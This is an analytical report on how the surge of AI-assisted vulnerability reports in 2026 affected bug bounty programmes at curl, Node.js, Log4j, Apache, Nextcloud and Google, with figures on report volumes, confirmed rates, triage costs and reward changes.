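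Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, announced on October 7 that the upcoming release would fix 22 flaws. By October 9 the number had risen to 24, and curl published all of them on October 14. From about October 17, curl received roughly ten reports a day. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, wrote that he had spent most of the week sorting them out.

The team responded by asking reporters, from October 26, to post Low and Medium severity flaws publicly on GitHub. It kept HackerOne for High and Critical flaws. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, wrote "We must act to survive" and said the flood of reports was the entire reason for the change. All the key maintainers were overloaded.

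Stenberg accepted that discussing these flaws before curl had released a fix would give attackers slightly more time to use them against curl's users. He limited such discussion to flaws that were not terrible, which make up most of what curl receives. Over the past few years, the team could quickly rate more than 90% of submissions below High severity. Secrecy also protects users less than it used to. Willy Tarreau, who maintains the load balancer HAProxy, argued in April that hiding a flaw is pointless if widely available tools can find it, because somebody else may publish it the next day.

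Handling reports in public does not reduce the work each one requires, but Stenberg hoped more people would share that work. Anyone can now comment while the team decides whether a suspected flaw is a vulnerability and how serious it is. Stenberg (2026) explained this process in *Scrutinize our assessments*. The team marks each stage with labels, which GitHub's public bug tracker has but its private reporting tool lacked.

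By November 21, curl had accepted code from more than 200 people in 2026, more than in any earlier year. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] November 21, 2026*, thought the larger number of public issues gave newcomers more places to start. When the team decides that a supposed vulnerability is an ordinary bug, the report is already where ordinary bugs are handled, and a volunteer may pick it up. But Stenberg now spends more time reviewing these volunteers' code, which is often written with AI help. In October, curl limited each contributor to two open code submissions at a time.

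On December 5, curl had 19 vulnerabilities waiting for a release four days later. OSS Scanner had delivered 25 more findings that week, all rated Low, and the team put off reviewing them until after the release. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] December 5, 2026*, said reports were still arriving in large numbers but had become harder to count because most now went straight to GitHub.

### Did ending the bounty work?

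Stenberg said in January that he wanted to remove the incentive to send badly researched reports, and by that standard the year looks like a success. Slop fell from about a fifth of submissions in mid-2025 to an occasional nuisance, and people kept reporting real flaws without payment. The three releases from June to October fixed 51 vulnerabilities, whereas the bounty had brought in 87 in almost seven years. If all 51 had qualified for a reward, they would have cost over 25,000 USD even at the roughly 500 USD that curl used to pay for a low-severity flaw.

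The number of reports gives a much less settled picture.

| Period | Reward offered | Reports | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | Yes | about 2 a week | about 5% |
| January 1–16, 2026 | Yes | one every 19 hours | below 5% (figure for 2025 onwards) |
| April 2026 | No | one every 20 hours | 15–16% |
| First week of August | No | 7 | 1 of the 7 |
| About October 17–24 | No | about 10 a day | 13 awaiting release by October 24 |
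| Week to November 21 | No | 8 | none |

Comparing single months is not a fair test of what ending the reward did, because the volume of reports varied so much from month to month while curl's policy on money stayed the same. Comparing January with August would suggest that ending the reward cut the volume sharply, but comparing January with October would suggest that it made things far worse.

The quality of the reports is a better guide, since the improvement was large and lasted. But between January and April the reward ended, the platform changed twice and AI tools got better, and any of these might have caused the improvement.

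The change of platform is the easiest explanation to dismiss. If slop had fallen because its senders could not find the new address, it should have returned when curl went back to HackerOne in March, but it did not. HackerOne might have improved its filtering while curl was away, but Stenberg wrote on LinkedIn that the company had done basically nothing new that could explain the difference. The move may still account for some or all of the dip in February.

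Stenberg credited the tools. In April, a reader asked what curl had changed and why report quality had risen so suddenly in March, a month after the reward ended. Posting as bagder (2026), Stenberg replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". He was explaining the March rise, not saying that ending the reward had no effect on slop.

Still, better tools could have made the slop disappear even if the same people were sending reports just as carelessly. Someone who asks a model for a vulnerability in curl and forwards the answer unread sends slop if the model is wrong, but a valid report if it is right.

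Good AI-assisted reports had also begun to arrive before the bounty ended. In mid-December 2025, curl had three vulnerabilities waiting for release, all found by AI tools, according to Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] December 13, 2025*. Two of the six reports that week were clearly slop.

In April, Stenberg asked other projects on Mastodon whether they were seeing the same trend, and people from 27 of them said yes, including Firefox, the Linux kernel, Python and Ruby. etn.se's *New problem* describes a LinkedIn discussion in which maintainers of glibc, Vim and Node.js also agreed with him. curl's decision cannot have caused an improvement in all these projects. Firefox is especially useful here because Mozilla has a long-standing bounty. The Mastodon poll was informal, and people who had noticed nothing had little reason to answer, so it doesn't show how common the improvement was.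 But it is good evidence that reports could improve without a project ending its bounty.

The evidence from 2025 also counts against the view that money was the main problem. Some other projects that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node.js and Rails, saw no surge like curl's, according to HackerOne figures that Stenberg published in January. If a reward alone were enough to attract such a surge, those projects should have had one too.

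This doesn't rule out the reward as a cause. Money may have mattered only in combination with something particular to curl, such as its fame or its use of C, a language in which a model can make almost any copying of text sound dangerous. The group was also small, and its members may have had different rules about who could report and what qualified. HackerOne's comparison shows that a bounty did not always bring a flood of reports in 2025, but it doesn't show what would have happened to curl that year without a bounty.

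After Stenberg's talk at FOSDEM, an open-source conference in Brussels, an audience member said that their project had never had a bounty but had still seen a 600% increase in reports of this kind, according to Brockmeier's article. They asked what they could do, since they had no reward to remove. Stenberg answered that every way of limiting bad reports also makes it harder to submit good ones. People clearly do send such reports without being paid, but the project is unnamed and its starting figure is unknown, so the increase could be as small as from one report to seven.

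Better tools therefore probably explain most of the improvement at curl. Ending the reward may have deterred some people in February, when the number of reports fell and the tools can't have been much better than in January. Nobody can say how many, because curl moved to GitHub on the same day the reward ended.

A stronger, though hypothetical, argument for the decision is that curl could have received many more reports if it had still been paying. Reports doubled even without a reward, and the team was already struggling to handle them. With the tools of 2026, a bounty would have been far more attractive to reporters than in 2025. The share of reports that were confirmed rose from 5% to 15%, which would have tripled the expected reward per submission.

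Stenberg worried in 2025 that curl would lose highly skilled reporters, and it is still unclear whether it has. The total of confirmed flaws went up, but AI companies found many of them. Aisle alone reported six of the 18 that curl published in June, and Anthropic found the High-severity one. These companies have products to promote and can afford to report flaws for free. The total could therefore have risen even if several independent researchers who used to look for bugs in curl for the money had left.

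### Real bugs that hardly matter

In 2026 the team spends much of its triage time on claims that are true, whereas in 2025 it spent most of that time disproving false ones. This is a better use of the team's time, but triage now takes longer.

Triage hours per confirmed flaw, the measure used earlier, leaves out everything that happens after confirmation. Someone has to write a patch, work out when the bug entered the code, write an advisory and register the CVE. If all this takes a further *a* hours per flaw, then N reports take

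N × (h + p × a)

hours, where h is the triage time per report and p is the confirmed rate. Between 2025 and April 2026 N doubled and p at least tripled, so the number of flaws to fix and document rose at least sixfold.

The triage time h went up too. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, an October talk, Stenberg (2026) said that assessing a report took hours to days, that better reports took longer, and that few of them came with a fix. If a confirmed flaw takes ten extra hours, four reports a week at three hours each, with 5% confirmed, take 14 hours. Eight reports a week at six hours each, with 15% confirmed, take 60 hours, more than the 50 that Stenberg normally works. The three-, six- and ten-hour figures are guesses, but they show how a project can receive much better reports and still fall behind.

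Releases also take more work. curl maintains three older versions for users who don't want to upgrade, and Stenberg had to prepare 55 separate patches to fix October's 24 flaws in those versions, as Stenberg (2026) noted in *[Daniel's week] October 16, 2026*.

The clearest example of the new kind of burden is a scan that curl asked for. After Anthropic found the High-severity flaw, Stenberg thought it would be useful to enrol curl in OSS Scanner. Early on November 5 the team received one email with 45 suspected vulnerabilities, each with a write-up and code to reproduce it, and many with a suggested patch. Anthropic's analysis rated one Medium and the other 44 Low. About two weeks later, Stenberg (2026) reported in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team had classified five as vulnerabilities, 36 as ordinary bugs, three as not bugs, and one as wrong.

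Of the 45 findings, 41 (91%) identified a real defect, but only 11% were confirmed as vulnerabilities, a lower rate than in April.

Part of the reason is that the team had become stricter about what counted as a Low-severity vulnerability, so some of the 36 bugs might have received a CVE a few months earlier. About 43% of the reports earlier in 2026 had turned out to be ordinary bugs, compared with 80% of this batch. The confirmed rate depends on the team's threshold as well as the quality of the reports, so curl's figures from before and after the autumn aren't strictly comparable.

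A smaller scan, which curl received in May, had produced similar results. It was made with Mythos, an Anthropic model then available only to selected organisations, and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, the team accepted one as a vulnerability of Low severity and classed another as a bug. The other three concerned behaviour that curl's documentation already describes.

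Many of the minor findings arise because libcurl, the library that other programs use, has so many options that the tools can try huge numbers of combinations. Stenberg complained of reports built on sequences that nobody is likely to use. In other reports, the failure happens every time, so any developer who wrote such a program would notice it at once. Reports of both kinds protect almost nobody, even when they are correct.

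A reviewer can reject a false report if the function it mentions does not exist or its proof of concept doesn't run. A true but trivial report passes both checks, so someone who knows how people use curl still has to decide whether the bug could hurt anyone. In his October talk, Stenberg quoted an example from the security company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a large business application cost 315 USD and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would cost 128,000 USD, about 400 times as much as the scan, not including the cost of any fixes.

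### The CVE dispute

The team discussed dismissing all Low-severity reports. Stenberg decided against it because the CVE Program lets reporters appeal. If curl refuses to give a real vulnerability an identifier, someone else can assign one, and curl still has to deal with the consequences.

He had just been through such an appeal. In late 2025 someone reported a bug in how curl checks the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. A certificate for `*.example.com` covers names such as www.example.com, but curl also accepted it for a host called .example.com, with nothing before the dot. The internet's naming system does not allow such names, so an attacker would need another way to make the victim's computer recognise one, and would then have to run a fake server under it. curl fixed the bug on December 8, 2025, but rated its severity "lower than LOW" and assigned no CVE.

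On February 10, 2026, curl learned that the reporter had appealed to MITRE, the US non-profit that decides such cases for the CVE Program. Stenberg explained the decision to MITRE, which asked for the same explanation again on May 28 and June 15 and ruled in curl's favour on June 24. In *a CVE dispute*, Stenberg (2026) wondered why the identifier mattered so much to the reporter but declined to speculate.

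Credit is one obvious reason to keep reporting. Ending the bounty removed the payment but not the credit. Someone who keeps a case open for four and a half months over an identifier that pays nothing presumably values that credit.

However, the case is weaker evidence than it first appears. The reporter filed the bug while curl still had a bounty, so they may have hoped that a CVE would support a claim for payment. They may also have sincerely believed that users needed a warning. An appeal takes little more than a few emails, so the reporter may not have cared a great deal. It was also the first dispute since curl began issuing its own CVE identifiers in 2024, and curl had published 57 in that time.

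Reporters' severity ratings are more informative because they involve many more people. When Stenberg introduced public reporting in October, some people worried that a reporter might mistake a High-severity flaw for a minor one and post it on GitHub. He considered the risk low because it was "basically unheard of" for a researcher to understate a problem. If reporters still exaggerate nine months after the last reward, money can't be the only reason. Credit, habit and the models' alarming style may also contribute.

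Some people seem willing to report bugs without the prospect of money or a CVE. In November Stenberg noticed a growing number of reports from people who had used AI tools to find bugs but did not claim that the bugs were vulnerabilities. Such reports still leave a public record of helping a well-known project.

curl still gives confirmed Low-severity flaws a CVE and credits the finder, so moving them into public view has left that incentive in place. The team can weaken it by being stricter about what counts as a vulnerability, as it was with the OSS Scanner findings. MITRE's ruling gives it some room to do so. But every refusal may lead to another appeal, and each CVE that curl does issue creates work for other people. Even a trivial one sends security teams all over the world to check whether they need to update.

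## Internet Bug Bounty, Node.js and Log4j: outside money, volunteer reviewers

The Internet Bug Bounty, which paid for curl's later rewards, also supported other open-source projects until it stopped accepting claims on March 27, 2026. HackerOne ran it with money from software companies. It awarded more than 1.5 million USD in total, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. Node.js, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser, had taken part since 2016. Node.js depends mostly on volunteers, who had to read every report before the fund paid anyone.

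### How the fund paid for a flaw

When HackerOne redesigned the Internet Bug Bounty fund in 2021, it invited its customers to pool 1 to 10% of what they already spent on bounties. In an example from slides for prospective partners, a company that pays 5,000 USD for a Critical flaw in its own products would contribute 500 USD whenever someone found one in an open-source project it supported. If 50 companies supported OpenSSL, an encryption library, a Critical flaw there would be worth 25,000 USD, and a Low one, at 15 USD per company, 750 USD.

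Under the rules in HackerOne (2026), a finder first reported the flaw to the project's maintainers. The finder could claim an award only after the maintainers had acknowledged, triaged and fixed the flaw and published an advisory with an identifier, a severity rating and the finder's name. HackerOne staff met weekly to approve claims, then monthly from April 2025. HackerOne paid 80% of each award to the finder and 20% to the project, because overworked volunteers usually did the fixing.

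Projects could add their own terms. The Node.js maintainers had the final say on what counted as a vulnerability. An award fell by half if the flaw did not affect Node.js in its default configuration, and by a quarter if the reporter had not proposed a patch. A reporter who threatened the maintainers with bad publicity could lose the whole award.

These rules protected the donors, who paid only for flaws that people who knew the code had confirmed and fixed. The deduction for a missing patch also gave reporters a reason to help with the repair. Stenberg had complained that curl's reporters rarely did so. But the penalties only reduced or withheld awards, so they had no effect on people whose reports were wrong.

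### What a fifth of the award pays for

The award for a Low flaw is 750 USD, of which the finder receives 600 USD and the project 150 USD. If 5% of reports are confirmed and each report takes three hours to triage, the figure assumed for curl, the project spends 60 hours on triage per real flaw. Its share, which was meant to support the fix, comes to 2.50 USD per hour for triage alone.

In general, if A is the total award, p the confirmed rate and h the triage time per report, the project receives

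0.2 × A × p ÷ h

for each hour of triage. The table applies this to three awards from HackerOne's slides, again at three hours a report.

| Total award | Project's share | Per triage hour at a 15% confirmed rate | Per triage hour at a 5% confirmed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 USD | 150 USD | 7.50 USD | 2.50 USD |
| 5,000 USD | 1,000 USD | 50 USD | 17 USD |
| 25,000 USD | 5,000 USD | 250 USD | 83 USD |

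Few flaws earn the larger awards. To cover triage at 100 USD an hour with 5% of reports confirmed, the average award would have to be 30,000 USD. Raising awards that far would also defeat the purpose. Finders get four dollars for every dollar that goes to the project, so the fund could not pay reviewers more without also offering larger prizes, which would attract more reports.

The fund's own workload hardly depended on the share of reports that were confirmed. Whether a project found one real flaw in twenty reports or in two hundred, HackerOne had one claim to approve and the partner companies had one award to finance. Neither HackerOne's award team nor the companies would have seen the rejected reports in the fund's accounts.

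### Node.js restricts who can report

The OpenJS Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Node.js, writes in *AI is stress-testing open source security. It’s time to step up* that Node.js typically received six or seven reports a month, but more than 30 arrived between December 15, 2025 and January 15, 2026. Only three had arrived in the same period a year earlier.

That comparison probably exaggerates the jump. The OpenJS Foundation (2024) counted 35 reports in April and May 2024 and 20 in June and July, or 10 to 18 a month, and about half were not applicable. By that standard, the holiday period brought two or three times the normal number. This was still too much for volunteers on holiday, and the team decided it could not keep up.

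Later in January, Node.js began requiring reporters to have a minimum signal, HackerOne's measure of a reporter's record, of 1.0. Newcomers with no signal could still send a limited number of reports until February 19, when the project ended this exception. New reporters, like those with low scores, then had to use Slack, a chat service, to contact one of the people responsible for security releases.

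The queue grew anyway. Reports rose 4.6-fold in February, which the OpenJS Foundation (2026) attributes to new scanning tools that use AI agents, and 65 arrived in March. Marco Ippolito, who triages reports for Node.js in his spare time, wrote in HeroDevs' *The AI Security Slop Problem* (2026) that the signal rule "helped, but not enough". By his estimate, generating a report took thirty seconds and reviewing it took an hour. (His employer, HeroDevs, sells security fixes for outdated open-source software.)

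March was the first full month in which HackerOne accepted reports to Node.js only from people who met the threshold. Most of that month's 65 reports must therefore have come from people with decent records, not newcomers with throwaway accounts. Those people may have sent them because they had started using the same tools as everyone else.

A signal score also falls slowly. Under HackerOne's points system, a reporter with 20 resolved reports and no rejections can have the next 20 closed as "not applicable" before the average drops to 1.0. The threshold keeps out people who have never submitted a valid report, but it is slow to exclude established reporters who become careless. The rule may still have saved the volunteers a lot of work, but nobody knows how many reports it blocked.

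Node.js next tried to make each report quicker to check. It now requires examples in JavaScript. Reporters could previously use Python or another language, which left a maintainer to translate the example before triage could begin. A model can translate an example in seconds, so the rule probably deters nobody, but it saves volunteers time on each report.

The team also built a tool that uses a language model to compare each new report with earlier accepted vulnerabilities and the project's definition of a security flaw, then give a confidence score. Ippolito called this use of AI against AI "a defeat", because any filter may bury a newcomer's real finding, and the newcomer will then give up and leave the flaw unfixed.

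In February the project's security lead went further and proposed handling all security reports in public, apart from rare exceptions. The argument, as summarised in the OpenJS Foundation's review of the first quarter (2026), was that most reports described bugs worth fixing that were not vulnerabilities. The reports were also so similar that anybody with a capable model could find the same bugs, so the argument went that keeping them secret protected little. curl adopted a version of this idea in October, for minor flaws only. The Node.js discussion was still open when the foundation published its review in May.

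### Two explanations for the end of the rewards

Until March 27, people who found real flaws in Node.js could still claim money from the fund. HackerOne then paused it for new submissions, but claims already under way would go through as normal. HackerOne said that AI-assisted research had made discovery broader and faster, and that the "balance between findings and remediation capacity in open source has substantively shifted". It wanted to reconsider the fund's structure and incentives, and in the meantime offered qualifying projects free use of its platform, including AI-assisted triage.

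Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* attributed the pause to the end of the fund that had paid for rewards, and did not blame AI or bad reports. Node.js had not made the decision to stop the fund and, as a volunteer project without its own budget, could not replace the money. Reports would still go through HackerOne, with the same response times and disclosure policy but no rewards.

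These accounts are compatible, because HackerOne was explaining why the fund stopped and Node.js was explaining why its own bounty stopped. The order of events supports lost funding as the reason Node.js stopped paying. The project had restricted reporting twice, in January and February, and kept the bounty both times. It also said it would reconsider the bounty if someone else funded it.

In HeroDevs' *Node.js Is Moving to One Release a Year* (June 2026), Matteo Collina, who chairs the Node.js steering committee, later attributed the pause to both the lost sponsor and the flood of poor AI-generated reports. He said someone could spend 100 USD on a model and turn it into a 1,000 USD bounty. He may well have been glad to see the reward go, but the project stated explicitly in its own announcement that the decision came from outside.

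HackerOne's explanation fits what was happening at the projects. A Node.js security release used to fix six or seven vulnerabilities normally, but the project fixed eight in January, nine in March and at least 13 in June. Volunteers had to prepare fixes for several supported versions at once.

It fits the fund's own rules less well. The fund paid for a finding only after somebody had fixed it, so a backlog of unfixed flaws cost it nothing. The reward did encourage people to add to that backlog, so pausing it might help. But the pause also ended the 20% share meant for fixing.

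Privacy Guides' *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty* points out that HackerOne left it unclear whether the problem was sloppy reports or too many good ones. The payment rules suggest it was too many good ones. Sloppy reports never led to claims on the fund, but each additional valid flaw did. The companies' contributions rose with the number of claims, so if AI tools doubled the number of flaws that projects fixed, the bill would roughly double too. Money may therefore have been part of HackerOne's reason, though it did not mention the fund's finances or say that any company had withdrawn.

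The pause did not bring the volunteers much relief. By June about two-thirds of the reports to Node.js were plausible, according to HeroDevs, so they were better but needed more careful study. In September the OpenJS Foundation announced that the team issuing CVEs for its projects would stop work from September 17 to October 6 because a surge in AI-generated reports was burning out its volunteers. That team serves many projects besides Node.js, so its workload isn't a measure of the Node.js queue, but it does show that JavaScript projects were still receiving large numbers of reports six months after the fund had stopped taking claims.

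### Log4j: public money and fifty reports in three months

Log4j is a library that Java programs use to record what they are doing. It became notorious in 2021 for Log4Shell, a flaw that let attackers take over a vast number of servers. According to Apache Log4j's *Log4j participates in the bug bounty program* (2024), it joined a bounty on the platform YesWeHack in 2024. The Sovereign Tech Fund, which the German government finances, paid for the rewards. YesWeHack's *Hacking for €10k rewards and a secure open source ecosystem* lists Log4j as one of seven open-source projects with such a programme.

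The rewards were generous by open-source standards. YesWeHack's *Apache Log4j* lists 500 euros for a Low flaw in the main library and 10,000 for a Critical one. To be paid, reporters had to send something the team could reproduce, and the rules recommended an automated test as the proof of concept. People with the right to change the project's code could not claim rewards, a normal precaution against insiders profiting from their own bugs. This meant that the volunteers who knew the code best earned nothing from the programme for reading reports.

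*Addressing AI-slop in security reports* (ppkarwasz, 2026), by a Log4j maintainer, describes the results. The programme received 32 reports from July 2024 to November 2025, three of which led to published vulnerabilities. It then received 17 in December, 20 in January and 13 in February, an average of nearly 17 a month, up from fewer than two.

The top reward was 10,000 euros both in 2024 and when the surge came, so a higher reward does not explain the timing. The more likely cause is that reports had become easier to write. ppkarwasz thought that most reports since 2024 showed signs of AI and that the recent ones were overwhelmingly AI-generated. Perhaps one in twenty described even a minor legitimate issue.

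At three hours each, the 50 reports from December to February would have taken 150 hours, or more than eleven hours a week. If one in twenty was legitimate, they contained two or three real issues, most of them probably small. Public work on Log4j and its sister projects had also slowed since December, and ppkarwasz wrote the post partly to explain that the maintainers were busy with security reports that nobody else could see. During the same three months, users filed only about 20 ordinary bug reports against Log4j.

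He proposed limiting the time spent on reports rather than the number of reports. Each member of the project's committee would decide how much time to give them, and he intended to give them no more than 20% of his own Log4j hours. The team would quickly sort submissions into "serious" and "questionable", and the questionable ones might wait weeks or months.

The advantage of a fixed limit is that if reports double again, reporters wait longer but the volunteers don't work more hours. The quick sorting is risky because a well-presented false report can look serious, and an awkwardly written true one can look questionable and sit unread for months while an attacker finds the same flaw. The proposal also left the rewards as they were, which the maintainers were not paying and perhaps could not easily change.

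It is unclear whether the Log4j bounty has closed. ppkarwasz mentioned curl's closure but did not propose the same for Log4j. The Apache Software Foundation, the organisation behind Log4j, notes in its *ASF Security Resources* that a number of bounty programmes stopped around the beginning of April 2026 because they needed to adapt to AI-generated reports. It does not name them, but the Internet Bug Bounty, which covered some Apache projects, was presumably one.

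### When the reviewer never agreed to the bounty

The platform huntr.com offered rewards for flaws in some Apache Software Foundation projects. This arrangement was even more one-sided than those of Node.js and Log4j, which had chosen to take part in their programmes. Apache had made no commitment to huntr.com, but its volunteers periodically evaluated the reports as a courtesy.

Then "the volume exploded and the quality imploded", according to the Apache Software Foundation's *huntr.com discontinued*. Most reports Apache received by any route now involved AI, but those from huntr.com seemed especially sloppy. Apache stopped accepting them and told the platform, which did not reply. Reporters can still check a finding against the project's security rules and send it through Apache's normal channel, but without expecting a bounty.

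Apache suggested that other programmes' closures, along with the spread of AI tools, might have contributed to the flood, but it published no figures. If the closures did contribute, some people who lost one reward moved on to another, and each project that stopped paying made things slightly worse for projects whose bugs still earned rewards. The quality gap between Apache's own channel and huntr.com suggests that money mattered, though the two groups of reporters may have differed in other ways.

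Nextcloud, which makes software for storing and sharing files, ran its own bounty on HackerOne. It wrote to past reporters that it would stop paying by April 22, 2026. *Nextcloud stops bug bounty program due to increase of low-effort AI-generated reports* (ph00lt0, 2026) reproduces the message, in which the company said that a growing number of generic AI reports made it hard to pick out the good ones. The company said it would honour the old terms for anything submitted before that date and keep its reporting channel open.

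Nextcloud said in its new policy that the suspension was temporary. According to heise online's *Due to AI*, it would accept only reports that the sender had verified by hand and could support with screenshots, and would treat the rest as spam. Screenshots are weak proof because AI can fabricate them. A script that the reviewer can run would be harder to fake.

Nextcloud's decision shows that a bounty can fail even when one organisation is responsible for both payment and review. Nextcloud could at least weigh the payments and the review work together, and stop when reading the reports was no longer worth the trouble. But it did not control every reward for flaws in its software. YesWeHack (2026) listed a separate public bounty from the European Commission covering Nextcloud as active at the start of the year.

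### Plans to start paying again

By early December 2026, none of the paused rewards appeared to have returned. The March notice was still the Internet Bug Bounty's policy. Nextcloud said it hoped to relaunch its programme, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. Node.js had the most definite plan. In June, Collina said the OpenJS Foundation was working with a group of companies to fund a new bounty, probably for High and Critical flaws only.

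With that restriction, the bounty would cost less and would stop rewarding the small findings that AI tools produce in bulk. But reporters would be more tempted to exaggerate severity, because a bug rated Medium would earn nothing and one rated High would earn the full reward. A volunteer would still have to read each report to correct the rating.

Sponsors could instead pay people to review reports. Alpha-Omega, which funds security work on open-source software, financed a full-time security engineer, Ulises Gascón, to help OpenJS projects from June to December 2026. A salary covers time spent on bad reports as well as good ones, and it doesn't give anyone a reason to submit more. Two OpenJS projects, Express and Lodash, reject between 70 and 90% of the reports they receive. Gascón has also been automating parts of the work so that they can continue after the grant ends.

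## Google: stricter proof, changed rewards and a paused programme

AI-generated reports have strained Google as well as volunteer projects, even though Google employs security engineers to read vulnerability reports and pays some of the largest bounties in the industry. It demanded stronger proof in March 2026, changed its rewards at the end of April, and on October 1 stopped taking most reports of flaws in its open-source software.

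Google calls its bug bounty a vulnerability reward program (VRP). Its *VRP 2025 Year in Review* reports that the company paid over 17 million USD to more than 700 people in 2025, a record and more than 40% above 2024. TechRadar's *Google will now pay up to $1.5 million* gives more exact figures of 17.1 million USD and 747 people, or about 22,900 USD each.

Some of that money went to researchers at four invitation-only live hacking events in 2025. They filed about 384 reports and earned 2.9 million USD, or roughly 7,700 USD per report, compared with curl's average of 177 USD. A public offer as high as Google's would attract many people using chatbots to write reports, but Google chose who could take part in these events.

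### What the March rule required

Google started its open-source programme in August 2022. It covers software that Google publishes as open source, such as the programming language Go and the web framework Angular. Projects are divided into four tiers, from OT0 (flagship) to OT3 (low priority). Reporters could submit two kinds of flaw. A product vulnerability is a bug in the software itself, such as a function that fails to remove all the dangerous code from a web page. A supply-chain vulnerability is a weakness in how Google builds and ships the software, such as a leaked password that would let an outsider publish a fake version.

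In March, Google's engineers wrote of a "massive surge in AI-generated reports" (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs*). Some reports gave hallucinated explanations of how to trigger a flaw. Others identified a real coding error, such as a buffer overflow, but in code that could never run or where the error hardly mattered.

Google responded by requiring reporters of memory-corruption flaws in the top two tiers to either reproduce the flaw through an existing OSS-Fuzz target or point to a patch that the project's maintainers had already merged (Rudra, 2026, *Google Has Shut Down Part of its Open Source Bounty Program*).

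OSS-Fuzz is Google's service for fuzzing open-source projects, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to find any that break it. A fuzz target is a short piece of code that passes each input to the part of the program under test. Under the new rule, a reporter can supply one input file. A reviewer runs the target on it while a tool checks for invalid memory accesses. This usually takes minutes, and the quality of the write-up doesn't affect the result.

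Google presumably requires an existing fuzz target because a reporter could otherwise write a new one that breaks a function by passing it values the real program never would. But OSS-Fuzz runs the existing targets continuously, so the flaws that are easiest to prove this way are also the ones Google is most likely to find without help.

The second option covers flaws that no existing target reaches. The reporter first persuades the maintainers to accept a fix, then claims the reward. A merged patch shows that people who know the code thought the change worth making, although it doesn't prove that the bug had security consequences. Requiring a merged patch moves some of the work from the bounty's triage team to the maintainers, so the total workload may not fall much.

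Google requires "higher-quality proof" for certain tiers, whatever tools the bug reporter used, according to a company statement quoted by CSO Online (2026) on March 20. The article also said that Google would "no longer accept AI-generated submissions", but the quoted statement contains no such ban. Someone who used a model to find a memory error could still qualify by supplying an input that triggered it through an existing fuzz target.

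In April Google stopped offering rewards or credit for product vulnerabilities in the two lower tiers, and cut the top supply-chain reward for OT2 projects to 3,133.70 USD. curl, by contrast, still credits finders.

### Higher rewards for Android, lower ones for Chrome

On April 30 Google announced new rewards for Android and for Chrome, its browser. SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties* gives the largest amounts.

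| Finding | Old maximum | New maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-click attack on a Pixel phone's Titan M security chip, with persistence | 1,000,000 USD | 1,500,000 USD |
| The same attack without persistence | 500,000 USD | 750,000 USD |
| Extracting data from the secure element | 250,000 USD | 375,000 USD |
| Full-chain exploit of Chrome | 250,000 USD | 250,000 USD |

A zero-click attack works without the victim doing anything, and an attack with persistence survives a restart. A full-chain exploit combines several flaws to get past all the browser's layers of defence.

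Google cut rewards for ordinary Chrome flaws, setting the base reward for a memory-safety flaw at 500 USD, with multipliers for flaws that an attacker could easily reach or exploit. Researchers pointed out that some rewards were now a tenth of their previous size. After a surge in AI-driven submissions, Google also ended two bonuses from 2025 for flaws that let an attacker run code or freely read and write memory.

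Google said it was prioritising categories "more challenging for automated AI tooling to find", as quoted in Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million*. It also said it was giving less weight to presentation because AI had made long write-ups effortless and Google's own tools could now explain bugs and suggest fixes. For Chrome, it therefore wanted short reports containing a reproducer, or proof of concept, and anything else needed to validate the problem and send it to the right team.

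Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* quotes Google as expecting its total rewards to rise in 2026 even though single payments might fall, so Google was not trying to reduce its total spending. It evidently expected many more valid reports. If the average payment halved, for example, Google would have to reward more than twice as many reports to exceed the 2025 total.

An AI-assisted exploit soon weakened the case for paying most for what AI finds difficult. In October, Google paid 250,000 USD to XBOW, a company that builds AI hacking tools, for a full-chain Chrome exploit. *Google pays record $250,000 bounty for AI-assisted Chrome exploit* (Cubbins, 2026) reports that XBOW's researchers built it in six days with an OpenAI model.

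However, an exploit like this is still hard to fake, because reviewers can run it on a test machine and see whether it takes over the browser. A fluent description isn't enough. If AI makes such exploits common, Google will have to pay more often or lower its rewards, but its reviewers won't have to spend days disproving false claims. The triage workload depends more on how hard a claim is to fake than on how hard the flaw is to find.

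On October 13 Google partly reversed its cuts to Chrome bug bounties. *Google Partially Reverses Chrome Bug Bounty Cuts* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a new focus on complex memory-safety flaws. The base reward for memory corruption rose from 500 to 2,000 USD, according to *Google will pay you up to $20,000 for Chrome security bugs* (Gangwar, 2026). Reports of controlled reads, in which the attacker chooses what memory to read, now earn 4,000 USD in Chrome's more sensitive processes, and high-impact flaws earn up to 20,000 USD.

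Google raised rewards for Chrome reports less than two weeks after it closed much of the open-source programme. Perhaps 500 USD had been too little to keep skilled people looking for bugs. Google had also raised rewards in 2024, and economists have since studied that change.

### The pause on October 1

Google blamed the pause on a sharp increase in automated reports and said the "vast majority" of them were invalid, as Markovic (2026) reported in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*. Google stopped accepting product vulnerabilities in all four tiers, including flagship projects. Reports sent before October 1 were unaffected.

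Google continued to accept supply-chain reports, with rewards from 500 USD for OT2 projects to 31,337 USD for flagship ones. It may still accept some product flaws through its Cloud bounty if they affect a Cloud product. Google directed reporters to its other bounties and to the Patch Rewards Program, which pays for fixes.

Google promised an update in the first quarter of 2027, but did not say when or in what form product reports would return. *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026) nevertheless describes the programme as suspended until 2027.

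A rough calculation shows why even a rich company might stop. If 5% of reports were valid, as at curl in 2025, and each report took three hours to triage, finding one real flaw would take 60 hours. At 250 USD an hour, the top of the range that Pesoli and colleagues assume for expert validators, that would cost 15,000 USD, twice the 7,500 USD maximum that Google had advertised for a product vulnerability. Google could afford this, but its engineers could probably find more flaws by spending those hours on something else.

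### Why the proof requirement did not prevent the pause

Google has not published the number of submissions, the share that were valid, or a breakdown by project and type of flaw. The phrase "vast majority" describes only the automated submissions, so it doesn't give the confirmed rate for the whole programme. Without these figures, nobody outside Google can tell how well the March rule worked.

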